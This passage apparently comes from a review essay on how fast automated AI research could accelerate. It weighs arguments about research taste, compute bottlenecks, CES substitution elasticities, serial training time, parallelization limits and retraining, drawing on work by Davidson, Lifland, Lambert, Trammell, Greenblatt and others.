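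On this reading, the limit must come from compute and experiments, because AI has by definition taken over all the labour. Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on the misreading. He no longer expected the law to slow progress after each milestone, but now thought the milestones might take longer to reach because they are defined so strictly. He still found the multipliers hard to believe, and wanted to know whether a laboratory could achieve them with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data.

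That question is how much more a better researcher can learn from the same chips. Greenblatt thought much better taste and flawless execution could make experiments over a hundred times more useful. He reasoned that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best. An AI twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the median would then be a hundred times better than the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same extrapolation from their survey figure of 3.25 and get about ten. A threefold difference between the guesses about today's employees therefore becomes a tenfold difference between the predictions for superhuman AI.

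Both extrapolations also assume there are much better experiments to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland think taste could eventually improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans, because skill within the human range shows no sign of levelling off. But if the values of experiments were exponentially distributed, a perfect judge with 10,000 candidates would gain less than tenfold over choosing at random. A thousandfold gain would need far more lopsided values, new kinds of experiment, or ways to learn much more from each run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland count as part of taste. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, describes one combination that would give a 2,500-fold speed-up. AI would choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. The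 essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement.

Greenblatt thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high. He also thought its estimates of how long the work would take humans without AI were somewhat too high, which partly offsets the effect of the multipliers. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than in the scenario.

Lifland's estimates have since moved in the same direction. At the end of 2025 his group replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, in which research labour can only partly substitute for experiment compute. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he recalled that unlimited coding labour speeds up progress by at most about 15-fold in the new model if taste and compute stay fixed. If there is a very fast takeoff, he expects it to come mostly from better taste. His median estimate for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence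 is now two years, though this coder is somewhat less capable than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. He gives a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he identifies three assumptions behind the idea of runaway progress: AI can keep building its successors, each round brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency as it goes. He expects friction to undermine all three, so that in hindsight progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

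Some of the friction comes from the kind of research that AI can automate. An AI agent can already try many small changes to a model and keep those that improve a single score. But a better score often doesn't make a model more useful, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which a laboratory has to gain without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for automating model design, but AutoML never changed his job.

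Lambert also doubts that a laboratory can make good use of very many agents. A researcher with three or four agents gains a lot, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He cites Amdahl's law and expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds limits on parallel work to the usual equations for an intelligence explosion.

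Lambert thinks a smaller source of friction is that people decide who gets the chips. Companies already let AI work on local improvements that cost less than a million dollars a day, but he thinks they are unlikely to give it billions of dollars' worth of compute to run research from start to finish.

These losses would slow takeoff but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. In the twelve-month example, progress still ran away when experiment time shrank much more slowly than thinking time. The losses would rule out runaway growth only if they increased as AI improved. Lambert believes they do, because adding agents and compute produces more and more repetition, but he supports this with experience and analogy rather than measurements. Several of his examples also depend on the present division of labour. A researcher's inability to think up 400 tasks a day would matter less if an AI with good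 taste assigned them, though Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

Lambert wrote in March 2026 that the year would feel like a huge step, because AI was speeding up engineering and letting labs run more experiments on the same hardware. The doubled pace that METR later found at Anthropic is consistent with that. But Lambert regards such gains as fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experimentation. He thinks further leaps would require new kinds of AI, such as systems that keep learning after training, and doubts that these gains will produce them.

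## Experiment compute as an input that labour may not replace

Lambert and Newman both doubt that more and better research labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Economists have a standard formula for how far inputs such as workers and machines can replace each other. People on both sides of the argument about AI research now use that formula.

### A formula with two inputs

The production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combines an amount K of one input and an amount L of another into an output Y:

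Y = (a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the pace of software progress. Each is measured as a multiple of today's level, so all three start at 1. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. Starting from today's levels, 1% more compute raises the pace by about *a*%, and 1% more labour raises it by about (1 − *a*)%.

The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and enough labour can make up for any loss of compute. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the level set by the scarcer input alone. A taxi firm with ten cars, for example, gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. Between these cases, at ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb–Douglas function.

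Economists often quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a producer that minimises its costs raises its compute per worker by σ per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 (ρ above zero) and complements if σ is below 1.

When the inputs are complements, even unlimited labour brings only a limited gain. If K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, L^ρ is 0.63 with ten times today's labour, 0.40 with a hundred times and 0.1 with 100,000 times. As L grows, the labour term approaches zero and the pace approaches a^(1/ρ). If a is one half, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace.

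| ρ | σ | Pace with 10x labour | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | 1,000x | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 3.8x | 4.0x | 4x |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

In the bottom row, ρ = −1, which makes the formula identical to Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work speeds up. Higher values of ρ describe a laboratory that can partly work around its shortage of chips, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully.

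A hard ceiling on research speed can still allow a very large acceleration. The *AI 2027* forecast estimated that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about 118 years of human research. That work would take less than four years at 32 times today's pace, and about 30 years at four times today's pace. Progress would be much faster than today in both cases, but neither would be a fast takeoff.

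The ceiling depends on a as well as on ρ, and the usual choice of one-half for a is a guess. If laboratories divide their research budgets efficiently, a equals the share spent on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was compute, a would be about two-thirds, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to less than 8. The poll behind *AI 2027* implies a smaller a. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland's lowered figure, 40% of current speed with a tenth of the compute, implies an a of about one-third and a ceiling of about 200.

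### Epoch's argument

Researchers at Epoch AI used the formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. If experiments and ideas are complements, they wrote, the acceleration lasts only until compute becomes the bottleneck. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, they thought, the explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

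Tom Davidson reconstructs and answers their argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With *a* = 0.5, the manufacturing figure gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Once a laboratory reaches the ceiling and can't increase its research effort any further, its progress will slow down because ideas get harder to find.

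### Davidson's reply

Two of Davidson's seven objections to using these estimates for AI research concern the quality of the data. Economists struggle to measure ρ even in manufacturing, and in a typical study the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Both objections are sound, but they only make the estimate less certain, because the true ρ for such an extreme case could be lower as well as higher.

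Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a large influx of workers is short of equipment at first, and later somebody invents methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might find such methods within days or weeks. They could if thought alone were enough, but if a laboratory has to try out new ways of doing research to see which ones work, the adjustment has to wait for experiments too. Davidson also gives the extreme example of AI researchers who work through the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so that labour replaces the chips completely. He grants that this isn't practical. Those researchers would themselves run on chips, which could do the same arithmetic directly with far less computation.

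The manufacturing data also measure only the effect of more workers, not of workers who are smarter or think faster. Davidson cites an early result from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, in which researchers guessed that a company where everyone was as good as its best employee would progress six times as fast as one where everyone was average. (The published forecast uses 3.25, for research taste alone.) This is a strong objection to counting better researchers as just more labour. In the ten-week example, the team that could pick the best of four experiments doubled its progress without any more chips. Newman and Greenblatt disagreed about how far such gains could go.

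Davidson also argues that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. Developers can write better programs around an existing model, or use the model to produce data for its own training. In the CES formula with complements, the scarcest input limits output, but a laboratory needs only one route that works. But a route that needs few large experiments may not improve AI very much. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which nobody can improve more than twofold. They expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end when the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

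Davidson also objects that the ceilings are too low. He has talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the system. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of most of these. He concludes that a maximum below ten times today's pace is implausible, and that even one below 30 times seems too low.

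The survey of company employees for *AI 2027* doesn't clearly support him. If a is one half, their estimate of a fivefold speed-up from 900 times as much labour implies a ρ of about −0.4, the manufacturing value. If the speed-up has to be doubled to cover software alone, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argue, the implied ρ is about −0.2. These were five people's guesses, and the formula ignores the losses from duplicated work, but such answers from people in the industry make it hard to call a ceiling of 6 implausible.

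Davidson's remaining objection is that the scarce input is the number of experiments, not compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Labour and the number of experiments then both grow as software improves, and the argument for a ceiling fails.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these get larger as the largest models do. Davidson has two replies. First, smaller experiments may be informative enough, though evidence is needed on how well their results carry over to large models. Second, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total stock of chips over the past ten years, so the chips could support fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. He argues that progress should have slowed if such experiments were the bottleneck.

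### Does the formula fit the past?

Readers tested these claims in the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum copy of Davidson's note. One pointed out that the world total may be the wrong number. A company whose budget grows a hundredfold can still spend half of it on 500 runs, each at 0.1% of frontier scale, as it did before. Davidson thought companies had increased the size of their largest runs faster than their supply of chips, but he wasn't confident.

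A second commenter argued that a low ρ doesn't fit the history of the field. Compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 millionfold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If both inputs matter equally today and ρ is −0.4, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that 10% more researchers would have sped up progress by less than 0.3%, which is hard to believe. Davidson found the objection convincing and took it as a further reason to think that ρ for raw compute is above −0.2.

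He thought it had less force if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, each assumed to take 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. The number a laboratory can run has stayed about the same or fallen a little over the past decade, while the labour supply, adjusted for quality and duplicated effort, has grown perhaps tenfold. The ratio of labour to experiments has therefore changed by a factor of about ten, and the formula gives believable results over that range even with ρ at −0.4.

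The commenter also asked what would happen if OpenAI kept its chips but employed aliens who think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If this company would make progress about ten times more slowly, it would be surprising if better and faster researchers suddenly stopped helping at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. But the formula doesn't require the gains to stop suddenly, because returns diminish smoothly on both sides of today's level. With a at one half and ρ at −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes progress four times slower, and ten times the labour makes it 2.4 times faster.

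Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He adds that the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests that it matters sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

His overall estimate is a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without any new hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings. A laboratory whose software efficiency now quadruples every year achieves two doublings a year, so its progress would have to be more than eight times as fast on average. If the manufacturing figure applied to AI research, with a equal to one half, no amount of labour could produce that speed-up.

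### What the laboratories' spending shows

The same commenter noted that if compute and researchers are complements, meaning that neither can replace the other, this should also be visible in company budgets. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are complements, a company would respond by buying only slightly more compute per researcher, so the share of its budget spent on compute would fall.

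Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate σ for AI research itself. A company that keeps its costs down chooses its compute per researcher according to

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of researchers, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill doubles relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and its compute bill falls by about 30% relative to wages. Plotting compute per researcher against relative prices, both on logarithmic scales, should give a line with slope σ.

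The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose steeply as the price of compute fell relative to that of labour, which gave a σ of 2.58. If σ is that high, labour is a good substitute for compute, and limited compute does not put a ceiling on research progress.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a frontier run, and it rose because run sizes grew faster than compute prices fell. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest runs grow a hundredfold, each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. A laboratory that keeps buying the same number of experiments despite the higher price is behaving as if its staff can't replace them. With this change, the estimate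 for σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would bring no progress.

| Estimate of σ (standard error) | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
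| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The standard errors include Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about the data. Two standard errors above −0.10 is about 0.7, so the near-frontier result is compatible with both the manufacturing figure and no substitution at all. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones. But with the other way of calculating compute prices, the raw-compute estimate drops below 1, making the inputs weak complements rather than substitutes. If a is one half, the corresponding ceiling is around 300 times today's pace, which would hardly slow the early part of an acceleration.

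The choice between the two versions matters much more. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't change the estimate. But doing so changes the estimate completely. This counts against the raw-compute version, but doesn't show that the other version is right.

The near-frontier version also has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcounts moved with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed much. The ratio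 also looks doubtful for OpenAI, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that final training runs took only about a tenth of the company's R&D compute in 2024. The error would not affect the estimate if the ratio were equally wrong for every company and year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is.

The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies may have hired people and bought chips for reasons unrelated to their relative prices, such as a race to build larger models. And the data come from a time when nearly all researchers were human, so they can't show what happens when labour becomes faster and smarter as well as more plentiful. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

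Without a reliable estimate, other modellers have had to make assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, as an extreme case, that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, taken from a model of the wider economy. But "compute" in his model means the chips that run AI researchers, and he says the model can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion.

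### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes both a limited supply of experiment compute and better choice of experiments. It first combines coding labour from people and AI. The model treats coding tasks as strong complements, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit total coding output. It then takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. A hundred times as many coders are therefore equivalent to only a tenfold increase in coding speed.

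A CES function then combines coding speed with experiment compute to give the rate at which the laboratory gets through experiments. The median setting for ρ is about −0.155. Finally, the model multiplies this rate by research taste:

research effort = taste × rate of experiments

Lifland's 15-fold limit for unlimited coding labour is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201. With ρ at −0.155, a ceiling of 15 implies that a is about two-thirds. On those values, a hundred times as much coding labour would roughly double the pace, and a million times as much would raise it about fivefold. Experiment compute therefore holds back a laboratory with superb automated coders long before its pace nears the ceiling.

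Taste works differently because it multiplies the effect of all the other inputs. In the model, a researcher at the very top of the field makes 3.7 times as much progress as the median researcher from the same experiments. If AI taste keeps improving beyond that level, research can keep speeding up without more chips.

More chips also raise the maximum pace, but with diminishing returns. In the model, doubling experiment compute multiplies that pace by about 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's experiment compute grew that fast, the 15-fold limit would more than double every year, though the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would offset part of the gain.

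Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, and a fast takeoff usually requires AI's research taste to improve quickly enough to drive progress by itself. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the last, without extra chips or better coding. It depends on how fast AI's taste improves compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find. The same kind of condition applies to self-sustaining growth in general.

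With Lifland's median settings, taste alone produces doublings that each take 20% longer than the one before. If the first took six months, five would take 45 months. With the settings of the *AI 2027* forecast, in which each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, five would take 17 months and infinitely many would take 20. But the settings are very uncertain. Taste alone produces ever faster doublings in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

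The full model also includes growth in chips, so takeoff is faster than these doubling times suggest. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% to allow for things the model omits, including AI that speeds up chip production. He also thinks a laboratory with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs less compute, which resembles Davidson's argument about alternative routes. A correction in January 2026 slightly slowed the takeoff the model forecasts.

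There is little direct evidence for the most important setting, the speed at which AI taste improves. The modellers assumed that AI would pass through the human range of taste about as quickly as it had on measures of various other skills. Taste may be harder to learn than those skills, because a laboratory has to run an experiment to find out whether the experiment was a good choice. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when full coding automation will arrive. He expects little new evidence on takeoff soon, and thinks the disputes about how to model it matter more than better parameter estimates.

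AI research could speed up greatly without the taste-only singularity, or even fully automated coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and leaves out full coding automation and superhuman taste. In most of its simulations, research output still grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. But that growth is spread over about nine years and is based on the assumption that compute keeps growing at its current rate.

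## Time that more researchers and more chips cannot remove

The CES formula counts experiment compute as a total amount, so 1,000 chips running for a day are the same input as one chip running for 1,000 days. But even a laboratory with unlimited chips has to wait for one experiment's result before it can start another that depends on it. Extra chips shorten that wait only if they make each run finish sooner, which they can do only up to a point.

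### Why extra chips stop shortening a run

A language model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate which small change to the weights would have improved the model's predictions, and make that change. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until this one has finished. The number of steps that must happen one after another is the training run's *serial depth*.

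A laboratory can use extra chips to put more examples in each batch. Each change to the weights is then more reliable, so the run needs fewer of them. This works well while batches are small. Once a batch is large enough to show clearly which way the weights should move, more examples add little. A common approximation is

steps needed = minimum number of steps × (1 + C/B)

where B is the batch size and C, the "critical batch size", depends on the model and its data. When B equals C, the run needs twice the minimum number of steps. With batches ten times as large, it needs 1.1 times the minimum. Ten times as many chips have therefore shortened the run by only 45%, and the run has used 5.5 times as much compute.

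Alternatively, the laboratory can keep the batch the same and divide each step among more chips. The chips then have to exchange results before the next step can start, which takes time however small each chip's share of the work is. In an invented example, a 90-day run has 432,000 steps, each with 16 seconds of calculation and two seconds of communication. Ten times as many chips would cut the calculation to 1.6 seconds and the run to 18 days. A hundred times as many would cut the run to about 11 days, and no number of chips could get it below ten. Real speedups would probably be smaller, because communication tends to take longer as the number of chips grows.

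A laboratory can shorten an experiment by using more chips, but each added chip saves less time. If the laboratory with enough chips for ten three-week experiments at once put them all on one experiment at a time, and the proportions were the same as in the 90-day run, each experiment would take 4.2 days. That would be a big help to a researcher whose next idea depends on the last result, but all ten experiments would take 42 days instead of 21. The *AI 2027* forecast relied on a similar speedup when it assumed that a team with five times its usual chips could work about five times as fast. With the proportions used here, five times the chips would make a single run 3.5 times as fast.

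Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, also adds waiting time. The model writes its answer one piece at a time because each piece depends on the ones before. If an attempt takes five hours, ten rounds of learning from finished attempts take at least 50 hours on any number of chips. A laboratory can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that for many problems, including reasoning and decision-making, adding parallel computation isn't enough and progress requires longer chains of computation. If so, some future runs could involve more steps that must happen one after another.

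In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that a training run can take three months or more, and they consider training runs the most significant of the slow processes in AI research. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, less than half the length of one such run. To sustain that pace, laboratories would need shorter runs or ways to improve AI without new ones. Chan and colleagues mention that more efficient training could bring a model to a given level of ability sooner, and that a laboratory could keep improving one model through post-training. They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes hold back progress, and they think it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

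### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Other parts of research also involve steps that have to follow one another. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the standard growth models leave this out. He notes that these models include diminishing returns, so twice as many researchers may not double the rate of progress. But they assume that every further doubling raises the rate by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. He gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because somebody has to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

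In Trammell's model, a laboratory's effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research input = min(raw research input, parallelization technology)

Raw research input is the labour and other resources available. Parallelization technology is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide up the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. For the robot factory, it might be an accurate simulator of the production line that lets engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. A laboratory that had 10,000 automated researchers but could coordinate only 500 of them would progress as if it had 500, and adding another 10,000 would not speed it up.

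Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers limited progress more than a lack of ways to work in parallel. Automation could reverse this by multiplying the number of researchers very quickly.

The speedup depends on how fast the number of researchers the laboratory can use grows compared with the research needed for each doubling of software efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and at the start the laboratory has exactly as many researchers as it can use. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, so suppose the research needed for the next doubling becomes twice as large after every two doublings. After four doublings, the laboratory has 16 times as many researchers and needs four times as much research for the next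 one. If it can use all its researchers, the next doubling goes four times as fast as the first. If it can use only some of them, the gain is smaller.

| Growth in usable researchers over four doublings | Pace after four doublings | Pace after eight doublings | Time for infinitely many, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16x (no limit) | 4x | 16x | 20 months |
| 8x | 2x | 4x | 38 months |
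| 4x | 1x | 1x | no end date |

The rows match Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research input, the explosion happens on the usual schedule. If it improves more slowly than the research input but faster than ideas get harder to find, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, software keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate, which automation may have raised, perhaps by a lot, when it arrived.

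Modellers usually judge whether an explosion is possible by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. In Trammell's model too, there is no explosion on a fixed stock of inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs have grown. But if algorithms have improved faster, any of the three cases is still possible.

Trammell does not claim that limits on parallel work will prevent or even delay an explosion. These limits apply to adding more researchers, but AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter or developing better research taste. AI systems also won't leave to found competitors, which helps a great deal in some growth models. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could make AI researchers think more differently from one another than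 people do, although at present they think much more alike.

The model combines serial depth and coordination in a single quantity, but they probably have different remedies. Coordination gets harder as teams grow. Brooks's law holds that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the law to teams of people and AI. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form about 500,000. But copies of one model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain. Better software could bring later gains, but developing it is a research problem with the same limits. Serial depth is harder to reduce, because shortening a run takes faster chips or training methods with fewer steps. If the stock of chips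 is fixed, only better methods can shorten the run.

Trammell has no estimate of how fast parallelization technology improves. He says researchers have barely studied the question and suggests measuring how progress on a fixed problem changes as more AI agents work on it.

### Retraining from scratch

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines the time it takes to train each new generation of models. He starts from a software intelligence explosion in which improvements take effect immediately. He estimates that, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

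Davidson then divides each cycle into two steps. First the AI researchers improve the software, and then the laboratory uses it to train a new model. To double the overall pace, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the time the first step takes. To halve the second, the laboratory needs one more doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace now takes six doublings of software instead of five, or about 20% more software progress. Retraining matters more in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace without retraining, it now takes two.

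The argument assumes that the laboratory can parallelise training well enough that halving the compute halves the time. Davidson warns that if it cannot, retraining could slow the explosion much more. An algorithm that needs half as many steps halves the run, but one that needs the same number of steps, with half as much calculation in each, leaves the communication time unchanged. In the 90-day example, the second algorithm would shorten the run to 50 days instead of 45. After five such improvements, the run would take more than 12 days instead of less than three.

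Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model of a laboratory that suddenly automates its research. The laboratory has just trained its first fully automated researcher in a 100-day run, and its algorithms double in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the actual pace in 2025. It spends half of its compute on finding better algorithms and half on continuously retraining the model. In a second version, included for comparison, the laboratory does no retraining and every improvement takes effect at once, as a better prompt or a more efficient way of running the model would. Davidson measures how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations.

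| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day initial run | Retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a 100-day initial run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long, and Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months. With a 30-day run, it takes about twice as long. Some of this delay may come from a shortage of compute rather than time, because the laboratory that retrains has only half its compute left for research. The numbers are also rough. Davidson published them in a research note to get feedback, and his text and table give different figures for the growth in effective training compute over the first 200 days (a hundredfold or thirteenfold).

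The delay is much more than 20% because the spreadsheet begins with 100-day runs when research is already going ten times faster. In the simpler argument, laboratories shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so Davidson expects retraining to matter less if automation arrives gradually. Laboratories have shown little sign so far of shortening their largest runs. Davidson put the length of these runs at about three months for 2025, and Chan and colleagues put it at three months or more in 2026, though neither figure comes from a systematic survey.

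As with experiments in the twelve-month example, a minimum length for training runs would prevent a fast takeoff only if the minimum was long. A laboratory that trained models one after another could train four a year if each took three months, or 36 if each took ten days. If every model was much better than the last, 36 might be more than enough to get from human-level to far superhuman AI. Davidson's spreadsheet with retraining also leaves out improvements that the laboratory could make to its existing model between runs, through post-training and better tools. He thinks such improvements could allow a very fast takeoff without any retraining from scratch.

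### Three companies with the same compute

These models describe the wait but don't show how much a laboratory would gain from researchers who think much faster. Ryan Greenblatt approaches that question with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). He imagines three companies that use the same total compute, equivalent to 10 million H100 chips for a year.

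| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Like a frontier company that has expanded rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

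NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. For them, one calendar year is like 50 years of work, and the company's 10 million chips seem 50 times slower, which is like having only 200,000 chips. SlowCorp's staff think 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's.

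Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week. If he is right, having fewer, slower and worse researchers makes progress at least ten times slower. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large in the other direction, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. As in the example of an OpenAI staffed by slow-thinking aliens, anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would progress far more slowly but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the two cases differ.

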